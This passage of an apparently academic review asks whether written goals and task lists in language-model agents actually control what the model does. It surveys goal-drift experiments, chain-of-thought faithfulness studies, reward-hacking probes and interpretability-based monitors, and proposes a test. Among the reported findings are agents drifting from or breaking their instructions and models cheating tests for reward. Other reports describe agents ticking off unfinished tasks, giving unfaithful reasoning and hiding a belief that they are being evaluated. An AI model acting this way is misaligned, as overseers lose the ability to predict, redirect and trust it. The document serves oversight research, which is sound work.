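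The finding is provisional. It depends on one coder's judgement, and Fan and Lan say that a second author still has to recode all the D3 and D4 cases independently. They don't claim to have found every relevant system. Their method can at least overturn their own conclusions, since they began with six combinations of mechanisms that seemed to be missing from current agents and dropped one because a system called GraSP already had it.

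They also propose an experiment but haven't run it. An agent would classify each failure, freeze the state of the main task, work on a recovery in a bounded branch, return a result of a fixed type and save a rule. Researchers would compare it with existing recovery systems, using the same model, prompt, tools and budget. They would measure how often it recovered from each type of failure, how often failures recurred and whether the lessons transferred to other tasks. The proposal would fail if retrying worked as well, or if the saved rules did harm.

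Fan and Lan want at least three further comparisons. One removes the stored record, one removes the learning, and one keeps logging the record but stops it from affecting the run. The last is the most useful for judging legibility, because it tests whether the record controls the agent or only describes it. The experiment wouldn't show whether people could understand the agent's goals, though. That would need a study of readers, like the one Taylor and colleagues ran with their display for simulated pilots.

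### Subproblems that follow a failed attempt

An early language agent, *ADaPT* (Prasad, Koller and colleagues, 2023), reproduced one part of Soar's behaviour fairly closely. It first tries to carry out a task directly. If it can't, a planner breaks the task into parts, and the agent treats each part the same way. *ADaPT* was meant to improve on agents that either chose one step at a time or made a complete plan in advance, since in both designs a single step that the model couldn't carry out might ruin the whole task.

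ADaPT raised success rates by up to 28.3 percentage points on simulated household tasks, 27 on online shopping and 33 on a crafting game, compared with earlier methods. Prasad and colleagues found that in the crafting game, the number of levels into which the agent broke a task down matched the number of levels in the recipe. As in Soar, the hierarchy came from difficulties the agent met during the task. The "max_depth" setting in ADaPT's code limits how far the agent can break a task down, whereas Soar's designers relied on default rules to stop goal stacks from growing endlessly.

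The main difference is in how subproblems start. ADaPT creates them only after an attempt fails, while a tie in Soar stops the agent before it acts. ADaPT also responds to every failure the same way, by breaking the task into smaller parts. That helps when the task is too big, but not when the agent is missing a password. Soar records the type of impasse, so different rules can respond to different problems.

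Many coding agents keep a task list in plain English and hand parts of the work to subagents, which are separate runs of a model with their own instructions. A person can read the list easily. But if the model writes the list and ticks off the items itself, the list is more like ACT-R's goals, which rules created, than like Soar's substates. The model can mark an item as done when it isn't. On Fan and Lan's scale, such a list is explicit state (D2). It would reach D3 if the program acted on it, for example by refusing to end the run while the tests for any item were failing.

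A subagent resembles a substate because its temporary work can stay out of the main agent's context, and only a report comes back. But in a typical design the main model decides when to start a subagent, so a subagent's existence doesn't prove that the main model was stuck. The report is usually free text, which the main model must interpret. And if both work on the same files, the subagent can damage the main task before anyone checks its work.

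### Combining language models with Soar and ACT-R

*CogRec* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) keeps Soar itself as the outer program in a system that recommends films and other products. A language model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote about 500 initial rules. When Soar reaches an impasse, the system sends the model a structured question with the user's profile, the current goal, the candidates and the reason for the impasse. In one example, Soar can't choose between *Dune*, which a rule based on genre favours, and *The Godfather*, which a rule based on ratings favours.

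The model has to give its choice and numbered reasons, which the system converts into the conditions of a new rule. Suppose the model recommends *Blade Runner 2049* because the user likes cyberpunk and the film is cyberpunk. The new rule recommends any candidate in a genre the user likes, so the system doesn't need to query the model again for similar cases.

On a standard set of film ratings, the system's top ten suggestions included the right film 31.2% of the time, compared with 29.0% when the language model made the recommendations directly and 5.1% for Soar with about 20 hand-written rules. Most of the accuracy therefore seems to come from the model's knowledge. Without rule learning, the system did little better than the model alone. As it learned rules, it called the model less and less often.

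CogRec has a typed impasse and a learned rule, which brings it close to the combination that Fan and Lan were looking for, although it isn't among the systems they list. Its weak point is the rule's conditions, because Soar can't trace them through a language model as it does through its own rules. CogRec relies instead on the reasons the model generates, which may not be what produced its choice. The paper's simplified example rule also only proposes the film as a candidate, which wouldn't break a tie in Soar because the tied films are already candidates. Hu and colleagues call the system's reasoning far more trustworthy than an explanation written afterwards, but they support this with a single worked case.

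In another system, the language model writes the rules and Soar tests them. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *NL2GenSym*, gave it 100 water-jug problems in ordinary English. One model writes a Soar program, Soar runs it, and a second model reads the results and suggests improvements. The table compares the outcome with a basic set of hand-written rules:

| Rules | Problems solved | Average decision cycles |
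|---|---|---|
| hand-written | 84% | 27,019 |
| generated with a small Gemini model | 86% | 14.1 |
| generated with a Qwen model | 91% | 15.8 |

The shortest possible solutions average about 8 cycles. The hand-written rules were deliberately simple, so the large difference in cycles shows how much a strategy helps, rather than how the system compares with a skilled Soar programmer. The models could also consult examples from Soar's official tutorials, which include water-jug programs. But without the second model's feedback, the success rate fell by 23 percentage points and the average number of cycles rose to almost 3,000 times the minimum.

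The best programs are readable but show little of their reasoning as goals. For jugs of 4 and 9 litres and a target of 2, one program has preferences for filling the smaller jug and against emptying the larger one. These preferences settle many choices that could otherwise end in a tie and lead Soar to create a subgoal. A reader can see the preferences in the rules but would have to work out why they help. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one well-defined puzzle, that the repeated revisions are expensive, and that a revision doesn't always improve the rules.

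A program can easily lose Soar's automatic subgoals when it is translated to ACT-R. In *Evaluating LLM Translation for Prompt-Enhanced ACT-R and Soar Models*, researchers used older versions of ChatGPT to translate a simple counting program between the two architectures. About 70% of the first attempts had syntax errors, but every translation worked after human experts helped correct it. To move the program from Soar to ACT-R, the researchers had to represent impasses and subgoals explicitly, often with extra rules. Likewise, copying a Soar agent's rules into a language agent's prompt would not create an impasse mechanism if the agent's outer program lacked one.

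### A network always gives an answer

Soar's selection procedure can end without a choice, but a network that chooses among actions turns its scores into probabilities that add up to 1, so one option almost always scores highest. Even "I don't know" is another possible output. The outer program therefore needs a substitute signal to detect when the model is stuck.

The simplest substitute is a margin. The program could declare a tie whenever the top two options' probabilities are less than, say, 0.05 apart. If the model gives the three fixes for the website probabilities of 0.41, 0.39 and 0.20, the gap is 0.02, so the program opens a subproblem to compare the first two. But if, in another task, the model gives a wrong answer a probability of 0.97, the next option can have at most 0.03. The gap is then at least 0.94, so the program doesn't declare a tie. A margin wide enough to catch this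 error would turn almost every decision into an impasse.

Soar can also make mistakes without a tie impasse, but a programmer can find and correct the faulty rule, whereas a neural network may have no comparable item to find.

Close probabilities can also mislead. The two leading fixes may be equally good, so comparing them wastes effort. A Soar programmer can mark operators as indifferent, but a model could assign probabilities of 0.41 and 0.39 either because both fixes are good or because it has no basis for choosing between them. If the two options are different wordings of one fix, that fix has a combined probability of 0.80, but the agent would still stop to compare them.

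The result also depends on technical settings such as "temperature", which developers often adjust to make a model's choices more or less predictable. A temperature of one third cubes each probability and rescales the results to total 1, so the three values become about 0.51, 0.44 and 0.06. The order is the same, but the gap is now 0.07, so there is no longer a tie.

If the probabilities aren't available, the program can ask the model the same question several times. Wray and colleagues describe a method called self-consistency, which takes the most frequent of several answers. A program could instead treat a split vote as a tie. But if the model gives the same wrong answer 97% of the time, ten independent attempts will all agree on it about 74% of the time.

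Each type of Soar impasse would need its own substitute:

| Soar impasse | Possible signal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| tie | close probabilities or a split vote | confident mistakes |
| conflict | the model reverses its ranking when the options change order | consistent mistakes |
| operator no-change | a tool reports an error | actions that work but do the wrong thing |
| state no-change | every proposal fails a check of its preconditions | anything the checks don't cover |

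An agent could also watch for surprises. In *Proposal for Cognitive Architecture and Transformer Integration* (2023), Laird, Wray and colleagues suggested giving Soar a network trained on the agent's own experience to predict what would happen next in working memory. If events didn't match the predictions, the agent could tell that its situation was no longer routine. This could expose a confident mistake, but only after something observable had gone wrong. They described the design but didn't build it.

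### Calibration, verifiers and tool errors

One reply is to calibrate the model better, so that the answers it gives with 97% confidence are right 97% of the time. Some systems already act on confidence estimates. According to Fan and Lan, GraSP adjusts its confidence using its record of past success, and switches from a prepared plan to step-by-step ReAct when confidence is low. KnowNo asks for help when it is too uncertain.

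Calibration makes a margin more meaningful, but it describes a large group of answers and doesn't identify the wrong ones. Suppose an agent makes 50 decisions, each with a calibrated confidence of 0.97, and the errors are independent. The chance that all 50 are right is 0.97⁵⁰, or about 22%, so the agent will probably make at least one mistake. Yet none of the 50 decisions will trigger a tie.

A verifier, which checks the model's finished answer, can catch some of these mistakes. NL2GenSym checks generated rules by running them in Soar, and a coding agent can run tests. If the verifier is another language model, its judgment may also be wrong. Wray and colleagues point out that a model's reflection on its own answer can be as unreliable as the answer, and that checking the reflection could go on indefinitely. This resembles the bottomless stacks of early Soar, so the program would again need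 a limit.

Even a fairly good verifier can raise many false alarms when mistakes are rare. Out of 1,000 answers with a calibrated confidence of 0.97, about 30 will be wrong. If a verifier catches 80% of the wrong answers and rejects 5% of the right ones, it will flag about 24 wrong answers and 49 correct ones. About two-thirds of the resulting subproblems would be unnecessary, and the verifier would still miss about six mistakes.

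Tool errors are a more reliable signal. If a program won't compile or a file doesn't exist, the agent's chosen action has failed, much as in Soar's operator no-change impasse. PALADIN shows that an agent can use the type of error to choose a recovery. But the error arrives only after the agent has acted. Software can often restore an earlier copy of the code, but it can't recall an email that someone has already read. A tool may also report success when the agent has deleted the wrong file.

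Verifiers and tool errors reveal impasses best where people have already specified what counts as success, as they do when they write tests for software. An agent planning a holiday has fewer such checks, so its outer program would detect fewer impasses and record fewer subgoals, even if the agent made more mistakes.

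## Whether a written goal controls a trained network

In Soar and ACT-R, a stored goal affects behaviour because rules test it, so a reader can predict from the rules how editing the goal would change behaviour. A language model has no such rules; it receives its goal as text along with everything else in its context, and training has determined how much each part of that context affects what it does. The main objection to building goal structures around trained networks is therefore that the outer program could store and clearly display the right goal while the network acted on something else, such as a preference learned in training.

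Watching an agent behave well doesn't show whether its written goal controls it. If a coding agent's written goal is to make a login page secure and it writes secure code, the model might have done so whatever its instructions were. To find out, someone has to apply the editing test, for instance by changing the goal to put speed ahead of security and seeing whether the code changes.

### Changing the goal during a run

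"Goal drift" is an agent's tendency to depart from the objective in its instructions over a long run. Arjmandi (2026), in *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes*, measured it in an agent that plays simple interactive games. A fixed program holds the agent's goals and plan, and a language model can only submit proposals. The program accepts a claim about the game only if the model made a prediction before acting and the result matched it. A single setting removes the stored plan without changing the rest of the agent. The program still computes the plan it would have stored but doesn't show it to the model, so Arjmandi can compare the model's actions with that plan.

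The agent abandoned its stored plan on none of the steps Arjmandi could score when it was given the plan, and on essentially all of them when it wasn't. The second result is not very surprising, since a model that never sees a plan would follow it only by luck. The first is more informative, because it means the agent's actions stayed in line with a record people could read. But this comparison covers one game with three runs per condition, and one of the runs without the plan produced nothing to score. The agent also completed no levels in any of Arjmandi's 52 runs, so the result may not carry over to an agent that is good at its task.

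In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment closer to the editing test. Their agents managed a simulated investment fund and could maximise profits or minimise the carbon emissions of the companies they invested in, but not both. Each agent pursued profits for 15 steps. The researchers then rewrote its original instructions to make low emissions the goal, without telling it, and ran the simulation for 10 more steps. Throughout, messages in the simulation argued against whichever goal was in its instructions at the time.

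The GPT and Gemini models switched to the new goal immediately, but Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to. A version of Sonnet that reasons in writing before it acts did much better. Nobody could have predicted from reading the goal which models would switch. Menon and colleagues couldn't tell whether the failing models had missed the change or had given more weight to their own earlier actions. Announcing the change explicitly might have helped, so the test may underestimate how easily people can redirect an agent.

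In another test, the agents knew about the change in advance. Their instructions told them to minimise emissions until the fund passed a threshold, and then to maximise profits. Newer models consistently recognised when to switch, but Qwen3-235B and both versions of Sonnet had trouble following through. Menon and colleagues score drift as

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (A − M) / T

where A is the money in stocks that suit the goal, M is the money in stocks that don't, and T is the total. Suppose an agent enters the second phase with 100 million dollars in low-emission stocks and receives 10 million more at each step. If it puts all the new money into profitable stocks for 10 steps but never sells the old ones, A and M are both 100 million and its drift is 0.5. Most of the models made this kind of mistake when they took over a long run that an older model, GPT-4o-mini, had begun. A display of the agent's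 goal would have been correct throughout, and so would every new purchase, but in this example half the fund would still be in the wrong place.

Some models also drifted in a simpler test after inheriting another agent's history. When newer models pursued profits from the start, they showed almost no drift over 30 steps of contrary messages. But when they took over a run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted, only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered reliably, while Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift. Most models recovered well in a simulated emergency department, where the goal was to put insured patients first. Menon and colleagues think this may be because sorting a queue is simpler than trading stocks.

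Preferences from training can also compete with a written goal. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, gave coding agents a standing instruction and 12 programming requests in random order. In one experiment, the instruction was to make a payment service faster by not rechecking users' credentials before sensitive operations, while comments in the code argued for more security. GPT-5 mini broke this instruction more and more often, and by the ninth request it did so in all ten runs. It resisted the opposite pressure, from comments that favoured speed when the instruction favoured security.

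Anyone relying on the written instruction would have predicted the wrong code from GPT-5 mini. Its behavior may still have been sensible, since an employee who kept reading security warnings might also stop following the instruction. A complete goal structure for this agent would have needed an entry for security, which nobody had written. The preferences also varied between models. Grok Code Fast 1 sometimes broke an instruction to anonymize user records when the comments contained arguments that the full data were more useful. Some of these departures were easy to see because the agents announced them. When Saebo and colleagues had another language model look only for openly planned violations, it found the same rise to 100% for GPT-5 mini.

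Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) had introduced the investment simulation a year earlier, in *Technical Report*, and looked for the causes of drift. They first replaced the early part of a run with a single message of the same length that repeated one token. Most agents drifted much less than after a real run, so distance from the instructions didn't explain the drift. They then replaced the agent's own earlier responses with meaningless sentences. The more of these the context contained, the more the agents drifted. Arike and colleagues call this only suggestive evidence that models tend to continue the pattern of earlier responses, because most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

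At the end of each run, they also asked the agent which goal it was following. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which drifted least, never named a wrong goal, whereas GPT-4o mini named one in a large majority of runs. An outer program would still have the original goal stored after an agent drifted, so the agent's own statement can be more accurate than the stored goal. But the later models that recognised the right goal and failed to act on it show that such statements aren't dependable either. All the models in these three studies are older than the strongest ones of late 2026, so the rates may be different now.

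### Whether written reasoning shows what decided an answer

The model would write much of the text in a language agent's goal structure, including the reasons for its subgoals. The closest evidence on how far to trust such text comes from research on chain-of-thought, the steps a model writes out before it answers. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) defines written reasoning as faithful if it identifies every factor that mattered to the decision and correctly describes how those factors worked together.

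*CASE* (2026) gives a mathematical definition. If z is the instruction, x the written reasoning and y the answer, the reasoning is faithful when z affects y only through x:

p(y | z, x) = p(y | x)

Swapping the instruction while keeping the reasoning should then leave the probability of each answer unchanged. *CASE* warns that training a model directly towards this could backfire, because the model could meet the condition by writing the answer into its reasoning. The definition also covers only the instruction, so the equation would still hold if a preference for security in the model's weights shaped both the reasoning and the answer without appearing in either.

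*Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found that, in every model and data set tested, the final step from reasoning to answer was less faithful when the model was less certain of its answer. The rank correlations ranged from 0.33 to 0.80, where 1 would be a perfect match. This is a problem for goal structures because a model's stated reason may be least reliable when its options are closely matched, which is when Soar would create a substate and when people would most want to know the reason. The study found no consistent link between faithfulness and correctness, so a correct answer doesn't show that the written reasoning produced it.

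Many other studies plant a hint in a question, such as a remark that a professor favours answer B. If the hint changes the model's answer, researchers check whether the model mentions it. *Lie to Me* (2026) compared models' thinking with their final answers. By a keyword count, GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged the hint in 93% of its thinking traces and none of its answers. Two other models acknowledged it in about 98% of their thinking traces, but in 3% and 5% of their answers. An outer program that stored only a subagent's final report could therefore miss influences that the subagent had mentioned in its thinking. The overall level of faithfulness is less certain, because two automatic scoring methods gave 69.7% and 82.6%.

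A model can mention a hint without having relied on the rest of its reasoning. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) tests this by inserting errors into the written steps and checking whether the continuation follows them, which amounts to the editing test applied to reasoning. If the model gives the same answer it would have given without the errors, the steps did not control the answer. Earlier work cited in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) found that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to do the task. A goal structure may therefore be more accurate for hard tasks than for easy ones the model could do without writing anything down.

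*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) replies to the hint studies by arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, because an explanation can be incomplete without being false. Checking more runs of the same question turned up many more mentions of hints attributed to a professor, which suggests that the hint had mattered in runs that left it out. But mentions of hints hidden in metadata barely increased. The language model that judged whether a hint had been mentioned was also unreliable. Only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. So the hint studies may exaggerate how often models give a false account of their reasoning. Omissions still matter for goal structures, because a list of goals that leaves out a coding agent's preference for security will mislead people even if every entry on it is true.

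### Plans inside networks that play Sokoban

Some trained networks form internal plans without being instructed to. The best-studied examples play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an eight-by-eight grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, examined a network that had learned the game from reward. They guessed that the network represented, for each square, which way it would next push a box off it. To check, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a fact from a network's internal activity. For each square, the probe read 32 numbers from the network and chose one of five labels: up, down, left, right or never. They trained it on 3,000 games and tested it on 1,000 others. The probe did far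 better than one that saw only the board, so the network had apparently worked out the directions itself.

The researchers drew the predictions as arrows on the board, and the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. In some games, the arrows showed the network starting on a short route, dropping it because it wouldn't work and forming a longer one. The researchers could also steer the network to a different plan by altering the activity that represented the first. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque et al., 2024) reports similar results for a network of the same design. Changing that network's activity so that the probe predicted a different direction for a box tended to make the network push the box that way.

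These plans therefore pass the editing test, and they stay current because the arrows change as the network revises its route. The arrows show where a box is going, but it is less clear why the network prefers one route to another. Bush and colleagues think its method resembles a search that works forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time. Taufeeque and colleagues found only very limited evidence of search. They saw their network replace one plan with another, but found no sign that it held several plans at once or compared their values.

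The method also requires researchers to guess the right concepts in advance. This was fairly easy in Sokoban because each square of the board has a matching place in the network. A language agent planning a holiday has no such board, and a probe for its travel dates would not detect an aim that nobody had thought to look for.

### Subgoals that exist only as vectors

Hierarchical reinforcement learning makes subgoals an explicit part of the network. One part learns to set subgoals and another learns to carry them out, so nobody has to write the subgoals in advance. In the feudal networks that Alexander Vezhnevets and colleagues at DeepMind described in 2017, a "manager" sends a list of numbers, or vector, to a "worker". The vector is a direction in which the manager's internal description of the game should change over the next few steps. The worker earns extra reward according to

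cos(s′ − s, g)

where g is the subgoal, s is the description now and s′ is the description a few steps later. The cosine is 1 if the description changes in exactly the direction of g, and 0 if it changes at right angles to it.

Suppose the vectors have only two numbers and the subgoal is (0.6, 0.8). A change of (3, 4) scores 1 and a change of (4, −3) scores 0. In the game, the subgoal might mean reaching a ladder, but the numbers don't show this. Another training run could have produced the same behaviour with every vector rotated by 90 degrees, so that the same subgoal would be (−0.8, 0.6). The names in a Soar program are also arbitrary, but a reader can check them against the rules.

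Changing such a subgoal is likely to change what the worker does, because the worker learned by following the vector, but people can't read it. A goal in a prompt is easy to read, though the model may not follow it.

Researchers can name a learned subgoal by looking at what the network does while the subgoal is active. Vezhnevets and colleagues did this for the game *Montezuma's Revenge* and found that some subgoals matched useful waypoints. A probe like the one used for Sokoban could make the naming more systematic, but someone would first have to guess the possible names.

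Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe a newer method that doesn't require a list of names in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They train two copies of a language model together. The first describes a vector of internal activity in words, and the second tries to rebuild the vector from that description alone. Both receive a greater reward the more closely the rebuilt vector matches the original. They developed the method for language models, which already connect their internal activity with words. The subgoals of a game-playing network have no such connection, so someone would have to supply one, perhaps by having people describe what happens in the game after each subgoal.

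### Ways to keep the written goal in control

Supporters of an outer program can reply that much of the drift came from the context, which the program controls. The program could start each subproblem with a fresh context containing only the current subgoal and the facts it requires. The model could not then continue the drift of an earlier run, because that run would not be in its context. The results on inherited drift make this plausible, although Menon and colleagues didn't test it.

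Isolation wouldn't remove every source of drift. The security warnings that influenced GPT-5 mini were in the files it had to edit, and a preference in the weights is present in every context. Too little context also causes problems, since an agent given only the subgoal "make the upload test pass" could delete the failing part of the test. Rules in a Soar substate can read the states above it, so an isolated model would need some equivalent, such as a short list of constraints from the parent goal.

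The program can also check each result against the subgoal before accepting it. Saebo and colleagues scored their agents by searching the code for a required phrase, such as the call that rechecks a user's credentials. An outer program could run the same search and reject any code that failed. This would work whether the context or the weights caused the violation. But an agent could pass by making the call and ignoring the result, so the subgoal would control behaviour only as far as the check tested for what people wanted.

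In *DEEPREWIND*, Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues (2026) tested a more elaborate check on agents that search the web and write reports. Their program records which evidence supports each conclusion and blocks conclusions that would be hard to undo. If later evidence contradicts a conclusion, the program withdraws it and whatever depended on it but keeps findings that have independent support, whereas Soar drops the whole substate. With GPT-4o, the share of accepted conclusions that later evidence overturned fell from 31.7% to 13.1% under ordinary conditions, and from 46.4% to 20.2% when the agent started from the least plausible of five hypotheses. The checks made runs about 14% longer.

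This is fairly good evidence that an outer program can change an agent's course. However, the commitments are beliefs rather than goals, and Abaskohi and colleagues didn't measure how accurately their program predicts which conclusions will be hard to undo. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) deals with goals more directly, by training a separate agent to steer the system back when it drifts, while leaving the models that do the task unchanged. But that agent is also a trained network, so someone would have to test whether its written goal controls it.

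A third reply is to compare the written goal with what interpretability tools find inside the model. If the stored subgoal is to fix the file reader but the model's internal activity is mostly about fooling the tests, the program could stop the run. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes a narrow version of this, using probes built to detect an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward by cheating instead of doing the task. Such a probe can warn that an agent has departed from its task in this one way, but it doesn't show what the agent is pursuing instead.

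Tools that turn internal activity into text could reveal more. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases in which the model apparently believed it was being evaluated but didn't say so. They supported these findings with other methods. Such beliefs matter for the editing test, because a model might follow an edited goal more closely when it thinks it is being tested. But the method's training rewards descriptions that help to rebuild the activity and doesn't directly reward true ones, so a fluent description of a goal could still be wrong.

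Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains why Anthropic is putting more effort into tools that translate a network's activity into text. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic now runs production monitors built on these tools, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. For now, a mismatch between the written goal and the translated one is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't show which is wrong, and agreement doesn't prove that either is right.

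### An experiment to decide between the two sides

None of these studies measured whether a goal structure helps people predict what an agent will do. A direct test would compare agents that use the same model, tools and budget but treat goals differently:

| Condition | What the outer program does |
|---|---|
| plain | leaves the goal in the prompt and keeps no other record |
| logged | also records goals and subgoals, but never acts on the record |
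| enforced | gives the model only the current subgoal and its constraints, and rejects results that fail a check |

The logged condition separates the benefit of having a record from the benefit of enforcing it. Fan and Lan also want this condition in the experiment they propose.

Readers would see part of a run and predict the agent's next important action. In the logged and enforced conditions, half the readers would also see the goal structure. The difference in accuracy between the two groups would measure how much the structure helps readers. Asking them whether it seemed clear would not be enough. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* compares how important reasoning steps look to a judge with how important they are to the answer. Goal structures need a similar comparison between what people find convincing and what helps them predict.

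In other runs, the researchers would change the goal halfway through. In the plain and logged conditions they would rewrite the prompt, as Menon and colleagues did, and in the enforced condition they would edit the stored goal. The effect of an edit is

E = P(action fits the new goal | edited) − P(action fits the new goal | not edited)

If 85% of the edited runs and 10% of the unedited ones contain the action the new goal calls for, E is 0.75. Some edits should change only the wording of the goal, and these should have almost no effect.

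If the written goal and the model's trained preferences both favour secure code, readers can predict the code without knowing the goal. The experiment therefore needs tasks where the two conflict, and others where the goal conflicts with a pattern in the inherited context. It also needs more than the ten runs per condition typical of the goal-drift studies. Researchers would need about 100 independent runs per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 40% and 60%.

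If the enforced structure improved predictions and made edits more effective even in these conflicts, the objection would be much weaker. If the logged structure did equally well, the benefit would come from keeping a record, and enforcement would be unnecessary. If neither did better than the plain prompt, copying Soar's arrangement would have added little beyond a tidier display.

The researchers should also count the proposals that the outer program rejects. An enforced agent could score well because the model pursues the written goal, or because the program keeps blocking a model that doesn't. In the second case, the goal structure would predict the agent's behaviour wherever the checks worked, but it wouldn't describe what the model was trying to do. The agent could then depart from the written goal in situations the checks didn't cover.
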